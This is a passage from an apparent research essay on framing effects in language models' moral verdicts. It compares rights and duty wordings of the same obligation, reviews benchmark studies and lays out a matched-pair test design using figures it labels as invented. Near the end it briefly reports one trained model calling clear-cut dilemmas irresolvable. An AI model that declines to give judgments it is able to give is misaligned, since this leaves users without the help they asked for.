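We can reinterpret the earlier "should" and "should not" results by applying the first part of the design to them, with "agree" and "disagree" in place of "yes" and "no". For the small open-weight models, p₊ = 0.24 and p₋ = 0.77, so b = −0.53 and z = 0.01. They had a strong pull towards "disagree" and on average no detectable stance. The American models (z = −0.41) and the Chinese models (z = −0.42) opposed the proposed acts about equally, so their apparent disagreement came from different pulls towards "agree". Because Elkins and Chun didn't vary the order or labels, we can't tell from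 these averages whether the word or something else caused the pull.

The point-of-view results are harder to reinterpret, because models chose among several kinds of blame instead of answering yes or no. The large effects of procedure suggest that the answer format influenced those verdicts too, but nobody has separated its effect from the story's.

A bias towards "no" could create or hide a difference between a model's answers about rights and its answers about duties. If a tester described John's right and asked "May Mary delay?", then described Mary's duty and asked "Must Mary pay today?", a model with this bias could answer "no" to both. Those answers would seem contradictory, although they may not reflect any settled judgment about the debt. If the tester asked "May Mary delay?" both times, a strong enough bias would produce "no" both times, even if the model would otherwise have answered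 differently for the two wordings. Matching answers are therefore weak evidence of a consistent judgment unless the tester also knows how the form of the question affects the model's answers.

### Obligation, permission and the word "must"

A model might also treat equivalent descriptions differently because it doesn't recognise that one follows from the other. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this for obligation and permission. They wrote 640 short problems covering 11 patterns of inference, and asked five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4) whether the second sentence in each followed from the first.

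Some patterns restate a single rule in different vocabulary. For example, "You are not permitted to litter" implies "It is mandatory not to litter". This is fairly close to restating a right as a duty. The models generally did well on patterns that follow standard logic. GPT-4o answered 84% of all problems correctly without examples, 85% when told to reason step by step, and 97% after seeing one solved example of each pattern.

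Surprisingly, most of the models often rejected the simple step from "obligatory" to "permitted", though they tended to accept the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". This is inconsistent, but the benchmark's wording was partly responsible. One problem asked whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o said it didn't, because "can choose to" makes caring for your health sound optional. That seems a sensible reading, and most people would probably share it. Like "right" and "duty", the phrase "can choose to" suggests more than the logical relation it was chosen to express.

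Less excusably, the models tended to accept that if you may learn to sing, you may learn to sing or dance. They also accepted that if you may travel to Japan or France, you may travel to Japan. Together, these two patterns lead from permission to sing to permission to dance, much as Johnny got from ice cream to chocolate in Fine's example. Standard logic allows only the first step and ordinary usage tends to allow only the second, so the models seem to have followed whichever standard made each sentence sound acceptable.

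GPT-4o also did better on problems that agreed with common sense, getting 94% of them right, compared with 72% of those that contradicted it, such as ones with the premise "It is not obligatory to care for your children". This resembles the behaviour of the French students who relied on what they knew about trains and driving licences. The gap suggests that a model could pass a test on ordinary debts but fail one on an unfamiliar arrangement.

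None of the patterns includes the person to whom an obligation is owed. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model's answers reflect that Mary's duty to John gives John a claim, or that John's mother can't waive that claim.

Models may also be too sensitive to moral vocabulary. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took everyday statements that express no obligation and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". GPT-4o classed 2% of the original statements and 98% of the altered ones as expressing an obligation. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. GPT-4o-mini and several Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Exaone models responded similarly.

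"You must take an umbrella" means more than "You take an umbrella", so the two aren't equivalent descriptions. Some increase is reasonable, as the human ratings show, and an even larger one could be reasonable if the model only had to classify whether a sentence expresses an obligation. But the study does suggest that a single word can outweigh the context. Both halves of a matched pair contain a strong moral word, so this bias would produce different verdicts only if "right" and "duty" had different effects, and Park and colleagues didn't compare them. Both this study and the one by Ozeki and colleagues used models well behind the current ones.

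### Facts learned in one direction

Language models may respond differently to equivalent moral descriptions because of a general limitation in how they learn, one that isn't specific to morality. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to supply A when asked about B. In one run, a small version of GPT-3 learned descriptions of people followed by their names. It then produced the right name from a description 99.9% of the time but never produced the right description from a name.

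*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal task more carefully than the shorthand "A is B" does. If training presents the fact A R B, a fair test is whether the model can produce B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. Swapping the names isn't enough. "John has a right against Mary" implies "Mary owes John a duty" if correlativity holds, but it doesn't imply "Mary has a right against John". A model that had learned only the statement about John's right might therefore fail to produce the one about Mary's duty.

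The model could fail because it has not learned that the relations are inverses, or it may have learned this but be unable to recall the names in the opposite order. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these explanations by training small GPT-2-style models on invented families. The training text gave both directions of each relation, such as father and son, for some families and only one direction for the rest. The questions were about the families with only one direction.

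| Question after learning "Adam is the father of Ben" | What changes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of Adam? | The relation, but not the order of the names | Above 95% |
| Who is the father of Ben? | The order of the names, but not the relation | About 50% |

So the models could use the inverse relation and had trouble mainly with the order. Two further results support this. The same gap between orders appeared with symmetric relations such as friendship, which have no second relation to learn. When the training text gave people's jobs in both orders, the gap disappeared. Zhu and colleagues haven't shown that order explains the failures of large commercial models, whose training text is far messier than the text they used.

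Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest instead that a model forms one internal representation of a person when it reads the name as a subject and another when it predicts the name as an object, and never learns to connect them. In support, they found that ordinary transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn reversal well if each person is a single symbol instead of a name made of several parts. Both accounts imply that models can learn what an inverse relation is, but they differ on what stops a model from applying it to memorised facts.

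Rewording "John has a right against Mary" as "Mary owes John a duty" replaces "right" with "duty" and also reverses the order of the names. If a model responded differently to the two sentences, the cause might be the order of the names rather than the change of word.

For Mary's debt, though, the reversal curse is unlikely to matter much, because the prompt states the obligation, so the model doesn't have to recall it. In *The Reversal Curse*, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed facts almost perfectly when the prompt contained them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts about invented celebrities. Its accuracy on reversed questions was close to zero when it had learned the facts through further training, but close to perfect when the same facts were in the prompt. The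 advantage of having the facts in the prompt was smaller for nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

Very small models can fail to reverse a relation even when the prompt states it. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that a model of GPT-2's size, given a sentence such as "The son of Michael is John", could be biased toward the wrong name when completing the reversed sentence, and that more training data might even strengthen this bias. This seems unlikely to apply to the much larger models people now consult.

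Stronger models still have some trouble recalling facts they learned in training when a question reverses the order of the original text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The answer to a direct question came second in the original text, and the answer to a reverse question came first. Among facts that GPT-5 had evidently stored, it could recall 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. When it could think before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

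With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the connection in both directions but can't always retrieve it. Stronger models have appeared since, and if thinking before answering continues to help, the gap may be even smaller in practice.

The curse could matter more when an answer depends on a moral or legal rule that the prompt doesn't mention. Suppose a model has mostly read that tenants have a right to get their deposits back. If a landlord asks what duties he has when a tenancy ends, the model might leave out returning the deposit, even though it would answer correctly if he asked about the deposit directly. Nobody seems to have tested this. Well-known rules probably appear in training text as both rights and duties, which should reduce the problem, as it did for the jobs in the experiment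 by Zhu and colleagues. The risk seems greatest for obscure rules that lawyers and officials nearly always describe in only one of these ways.

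## How to test an AI system on matched pairs

Comparing a system's verdicts on matched rights and duties would not be hard. Two verdicts can differ because the system varies at random, because it drew a sensible inference from the wording, or because it reacted to the word "right" or "duty" itself. Only the last is a framing effect. A good test distinguishes these causes and also detects systems whose verdicts match for bad reasons.

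### Writing and checking the pairs

The tester writes perhaps 200 stories about obligations such as debts, promises, leases and care for relatives, each with a rights version and a duty version. Philosophers or lawyers who didn't write the stories then check that the versions match. For each pair, they could ask whether a reasonable person might accept one version and reject the other. The answer is probably no for Mary's debt but may well be yes for Ben's right to Ann's gratitude, so pairs like Ben's belong in a separate group with its own results.

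The reviewers should finish before anyone looks at the system's answers. Otherwise the tester will be tempted to discard pairs as badly matched just because the system contradicted itself on them. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of 14 models, annotators who had seen no model output decided which pairs entered the analysis, and the researchers wrote down their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

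Many of the stories should be close calls, where a change of wording is most likely to matter. To find such cases, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 657 dilemmas in two versions each, with doing nothing leading to opposite outcomes in the two. A model then answered as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher, and the researchers kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least two of these five consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Eight models recommended doing nothing in both versions of about 30% of the selected dilemmas, but only 12% of the rejected ones. Hard cases therefore reveal more inconsistency, but the rate measured on them will overstate how often ordinary users meet it.

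### Changing only the word

Restating John's right as Mary's duty normally changes the grammatical subject too. To separate the two changes, the tester needs four sentences.

| | John is the subject | Mary is the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Right | John has a right against Mary that she pay him £100 today | Mary is subject to John's right that she pay him £100 today |
| Duty | John is owed a duty by Mary that she pay him £100 today | Mary owes John a duty to pay him £100 today |

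Half the pairs can use the two sentences about John, and the other half the two about Mary. If the system is stricter about rights in both halves, the word "right" is the likely cause. Two of these sentences are clumsy, so it makes sense to also run the natural pair, which is what users will type.

The question should be the same for both wordings, with "yes" and "no" printed in either order equally often, as in Huang's balanced design.

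The tester should also vary which party deserves more sympathy. Both versions of a story have the same John and Mary, so sympathy alone can't make the verdicts differ. But if "right" draws attention to John, it may make the system stricter when he is a struggling pensioner and more lenient when he is a loan shark. If every creditor in the test were poor, the tester would mistake this effect for a general strictness about rights. Lee and colleagues also kept bosses and commanders out of one role in their stories, because a model might answer "no" out of deference. A tester of debts could make John Mary's employer in none of the stories, or in a known share of them.

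### Repeats, paraphrases and background

The tester repeats questions in fresh conversations, with the same settings, to find the repeat baseline, which is how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. The baseline should compare one answer with one other answer, as the comparison between wordings does. Repeating the rights question for half of the pairs and the duty question for the other half helps keep the baseline from being skewed if answers to one wording vary more than answers to the other.

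A second baseline uses paraphrases that keep the moral word, such as "John has a right to receive £100 from Mary today, and he holds it against her." Hwang and colleagues show why this is useful. Three small models changed their decisions in 36% to 47% of cases when a scenario was retold in the language of a particular value, against 18% to 22% for plain paraphrases. Describing an option more vividly changed 9% to 17% of decisions, which would have looked like a framing effect without the baseline, but paraphrasing changed about as many.

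In the last condition, both versions include the facts that "right" or "duty" might suggest, such as whether John has agreed to wait. This helps show whether the system's answers differ because it infers different facts from each word or because it reacts to the word itself.

### Pairs that should get different answers

The test also needs unmatched pairs, in which a relevant fact changes and the verdict should change with it.

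| What changes | First version | Second version | Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline | John has a right that Mary pay him by Monday | Mary owes John a duty to pay him by Friday | May she wait until Wednesday? | No, then yes |
| Who agrees to wait | John tells Mary that next week is fine | Mary's mother tells her that next week is fine | May she pay next week? | Yes, then no |
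| The kind of right | John has a right that Mary stay off his lawn | Mary has a right, as regards John, to cross his lawn | May she cross it? | No, then yes |

Some of these pairs should state a right in one version and a duty in the other, as the deadline pair does. Otherwise a system could learn to give the same answer whenever a pair makes that switch.

In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) used a similar safeguard for questions about law, medicine and finance. They asked each question in a plain and a negated form, which reversed the correct answer, so a model gained nothing by always agreeing. Their strictest score counts a case only if the model answers every version correctly. Nine open models could do well on average and still score close to zero on this measure.

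A system that always answers "no" never contradicts itself on the matched pairs. It also gets half the individual questions in the unmatched pairs right, but it never gets a whole unmatched pair right, because each one needs one "yes" and one "no". A system that reacts only to the general topic and ignores the details would also do well on the matched pairs and badly on the unmatched ones. Unlike the first system, it might answer differently from story to story, forbidding every late payment and permitting every broken lunch date.

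Asking about the same act in two directions also helps. In one scenario from Lee and colleagues, a person has promised to repay an old family debt. In one version, the question is whether to start the payment. In the other, a transfer will go through tomorrow, and the question is whether to cancel it. If a model answers "no" both times, the debt goes unpaid in the first version and is paid in the second. For Mary, the questions "May she pay next week?" and "Must she pay today?" would work the same way, provided that the story rules out other dates.

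### An invented example

Suppose a tester runs 200 matched pairs and gets the following results. All the figures are invented.

| Comparison | Pairs with different verdicts |
|---|---|
| Rights wording against duty wording | 24 of 200 |
| The same wording asked twice | 10 of 200 |
| Rights against duty, with the background stated in both | 11 of 200 |

The 24 changes mean little alone, because a somewhat erratic system would change some verdicts whatever the wording. The 10 changes when the same wording was repeated indicate how erratic this system is. If the wording made no difference, a new answer would be equally likely to differ from the first whether or not the word had changed. A gap as large as 24 to 10 would then arise by chance only about 2% of the time, even on the least favourable assumption, that no pair changed in both comparisons. So the wording probably matters. A reasonable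 estimate is that it changed about 14 verdicts (24 minus 10), or 7%, although nobody can tell which of the 24 they were.

The direction of the changes adds something. Say the system was stricter under the rights wording in 19 of the 24 pairs and stricter under the duty wording in 5. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the pairs that agreed and compares these two numbers:

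(19 − 5)² / (19 + 5) = 196 / 24 ≈ 8.2.

If each change were equally likely to go either way, a value this high would occur less than 1% of the time. This is evidence that the system is stricter when it reads about a right. It doesn't show whether the system inferred something from "right" or just reacted to the word, or which of the conflicting verdicts is better.

The test for direction can also miss an effect. If 12 pairs had changed each way, the statistic would be zero, but 24 changes against a baseline of 10 would still suggest that the wording mattered. For example, "right" might have made the system stricter about money and more lenient about favours. A tester therefore needs to compare the changes in each direction with each other, and the total number of changes with the baseline.

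Once both versions state the background, the number of changes falls to 11, close to the baseline of 10. The simplest explanation is that the system had mostly been inferring facts from the wording. There are several reasons for caution, though:

- The baseline may have fallen too. If the fuller stories produce only 2 changes on repetition, 11 is still high.
- The direction still matters. If the system was stricter about the right in 10 of the 11 pairs, it is probably still reacting to the word.
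- With only 200 pairs, 11 changes against 10 can't rule out a remaining effect on as many as 10 pairs.
- The added facts may have made the cases too easy for any wording to matter.

The tester could check the last point by asking the reviewers, or the system itself, whether the fuller stories are still close calls.

### When a verdict is too coarse

A verdict can stay the same while the judgment behind it shifts. Huang describes this with a simple model, in which the probability of a given answer is

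p = σ((θ ± m) / s).

Here θ is the system's stance, from −1 to 1, where 0 means it favors neither side. The wording shifts the stance up or down by m, and s measures how gradually the answers change as the stance does. The function σ turns the result into a probability.

If m = 0.05 and s = 0.1, a system firmly against the delay (θ = 0.8) forbids it more than 99.9% of the time under either wording. A system that leans neither way (θ = 0) forbids it 62% of the time under one wording and 38% under the other. The push is the same in both cases, but it noticeably changes the verdicts only in the second.

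A tester can therefore also ask the system to rate, from 0 to 100, how wrong it would be for Mary to pay late. These ratings would be useful even if verdicts were more sensitive, because the same-answer requirement covers strength as well as verdicts. The tester can also measure strength by using the ten versions of the story in which the sister's need grows.

Ratings are particularly useful if the effect is as small as the one Vishkin and Ginges found in people. Researchers often express such an effect as a standardised paired difference, which is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. With 0.26 as a working figure for the human effect, the number of pairs needed is about

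n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.26² ≈ 116.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. So roughly 115 pairs would be enough, and 200 would raise that chance to about 96%. This assumes that a model's ratings vary from pair to pair about as much as the human differences varied from person to person. They may not, so it would be sensible to run a few dozen pairs first and redo the calculation.

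Asking the same 20 pairs ten times each measures those 20 more precisely but reveals little about other obligations, so it can't replace asking 200 different pairs. Huang therefore uses the dilemma, rather than the trial, as the unit when calculating uncertainty. Similarly, 50 versions of Mary's loan with different names shouldn't count as 50 separate pairs.

### What to score besides the verdict

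An AI system can give the same answer to both wordings for incompatible reasons. For example, it might cite John's need for the money under one wording and the importance of keeping agreements under the other.

Snoswell and colleagues propose that a reasonable moral adviser should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, stay consistent across similar cases and make only reasonable mistakes. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, turn a similar idea into five things to score:

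1. whether the answer identifies the morally relevant features of the case
2. how well it weighs them
3. whether it explains why they matter
4. whether it combines the reasons into a clear judgment
5. whether it notices what information is missing

For Mary's debt, an answer should mention the agreed date, the sister's need and the fact that John could agree to wait. A scorer can rate the answers to the two wordings separately, without being told which wording the system received. The tester should note if answers about Mary's duty regularly omit that John could agree to wait, even when the verdicts match. A follow-up question such as "Who could release Mary from paying today?" checks whether the system understands whom she owes.

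Kilov and colleagues had 590 people compare answers from six models with answers from members of the public. On standard dilemmas, every model did at least as well as the human answers on all five points, even though the researchers had picked the best human answers available. But when a second experiment mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant ones. Most matched pairs are short and tidy, so a tester should put some of them inside longer messages that include irrelevant details, such as the sister's holiday plans or John's opinions about football.

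Scoring reasons is harder than scoring verdicts. When Huang had models from two families read free-text answers and record the decision, they agreed on 99.3% of the answers both scored. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026), Kierans, Dutt and colleagues asked models to supply the missing premises or conclusion of philosophical arguments. The model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with a human grader (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The grading model could also give no credit to a model that split one correct claim into two correct halves.

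Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1 on this test. Telling a model how many premises to look for raised scores considerably, in one case from 0.51 to 0.66, so the low scores partly reflected the format of the answers. Human graders should therefore check a good sample of the explanations and accept any wording that makes the point.

A well-written explanation may also have had little to do with the verdict. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested for this. One way to test is to change the fact the explanation relies on. If the system says Mary must pay because John needs the money, the tester can make John rich and ask again. An unchanged verdict would suggest that John's need wasn't decisive, although the system might have had other reasons it didn't mention.

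### Restating the obligation before answering

If a system fails the test, one remedy is to have it describe the obligation both as a right and as a duty before it answers. There appears to be no direct evidence that this works, but Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tried a similar method for social stereotypes in *DeFrame*. The model answers a question, rewrites the question in the opposite framing (for example, changing "men are more rational" to "women are more emotional"), drafts a guideline that fits both versions, and then revises its answer.

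Across eight fairly small models, the method reduced the gap in bias between framings by 92% on a multiple-choice benchmark. The improvement was smaller for open-ended answers. In one model examined closely, the gap in the rate of harmful answers fell only from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points. The method also needs four model calls per question.

Lee and colleagues got mixed results from other ways of making a model think before it answers. In their dilemmas, a consistent model prefers the same outcome in both versions. The table gives averages over eight models.

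| Instruction | Same outcome both times | Inaction both times | Action both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| Reason step by step | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| State a moral principle first | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Argue against a tentative answer | 54% | 40% | 5% |
| Imagine the mirrored version | 42% | 57% | 1% |

The models became much less consistent when they imagined the other version, which seems to count against restating the obligation. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two harmful instructions make a model commit to a tentative answer and then rationalise it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lim and colleagues' method also begins with an initial answer. The comparison is also imperfect, because the mirrored version reverses what happens if nobody acts, while restating a right as a duty reverses nothing. Still, it seems safer to restate the obligation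 before giving any verdict.

Both helpful instructions also doubled or nearly doubled the share of cases in which models recommended acting both times, which is inconsistent too. Stating a principle first raised the rate at which one small Llama model recommended inaction both times from 49% to 90%. Hwang and colleagues found that asking three small models to reason first, or to be objective, increased the number of decisions that changed with the framing. The request for objectivity raised the average share from 29% to 51% in one model and from 22% to 52% in another.

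On this evidence, the most promising option is probably to have the system convert either wording into one standard record of the obligation and judge from that, as Tversky and Kahneman's work suggests. This is similar to stating a principle first, and it also avoids counting the debt twice. Whether it works for matched pairs is unknown, and because results vary so much between models, someone would need to test it on each system.

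### Asking a clarifying question

If the answers differ because the system is guessing at missing facts, it should ask about them instead. It should ask only about facts that could change the verdict, and do so under both wordings. A system that asks whether John has agreed to wait when the question mentions his right, but not when it mentions the duty owed to him, is still treating the two descriptions differently.

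The evidence here is indirect. Only 3 of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models can tell that they need more information. In the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues, four of the six models did better than the human answers at identifying further information that might matter, but the researchers had asked the models to identify it. That doesn't establish that a model would request information without prompting, or that its answers to the two wordings would agree once it had the reply.

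A tester could leave one important fact out of each story, let the system ask for it, and give the same reply in both the right and duty wordings. If the user doesn't want to answer questions, the system can give a conditional verdict instead.

A clarifying question won't help if the system already has all the facts and its answer changes because of the word "right" or "duty". In the invented example, stating the background removed most of the difference, so asking for it might too.

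### Training on pairs

Developers could also train a system to answer both wordings alike. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes two common approaches, which are adding more wordings of each task to the training data and penalising the model when its answers to equivalent wordings diverge. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) developed a version that doesn't need to be given correct answers. It treats the answer the model gives to most wordings of a question as correct, and trains the model towards it. Agreement between wordings rose by about 12% on average over 11 sets of ordinary language tasks, and it also improved on wordings the model hadn't seen in training.

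This method would be awkward for matched pairs. It skips any question on which no answer has a strict majority, and when a system gives conflicting verdicts on two wordings, neither verdict has one, so the system would learn nothing from the pairs that matter. If the word "right" consistently changed the verdict, using five paraphrases of each wording would just produce a tie of five against five. Using more paraphrases of one wording than of the other would break the tie arbitrarily. Somebody has to decide which verdict is better, or at least which reasons are.

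No published study seems to have trained a model on matched moral descriptions. The nearest evidence, from *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), is a warning. The study trained a small Gemma model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, and rewarded the arguments the model itself judged better. After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But the model accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of advice posts, up from 5.2%, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

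Putting four chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, made the original model even less sensitive to order, at 2.1%. With those examples, it accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts and called 32 of 587 clear-cut cases irresolvable, up from 5. A system that declines to judge either wording is consistent, but it doesn't help Mary.

Hwang and colleagues instead adjusted a model's internal activity as it processed the question, shifting it towards the model's stated values and away from patterns linked to vivid or urgent language. The share of decisions that changed fell from 29% to 13% in one model, but only from 22% to 18% in another. Nobody has tried this method on rights and duties either.

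Anyone who trains on matched pairs should also train on unmatched ones, and hold back some of each for testing. Suppose training cuts the conflicting verdicts from 24 to 3, but the number of unmatched pairs the system gets right falls from 36 out of 40 to 20. The old version was then better for John and Mary, because the new one has probably learned to ignore deadlines and waivers as well as the difference between "right" and "duty".
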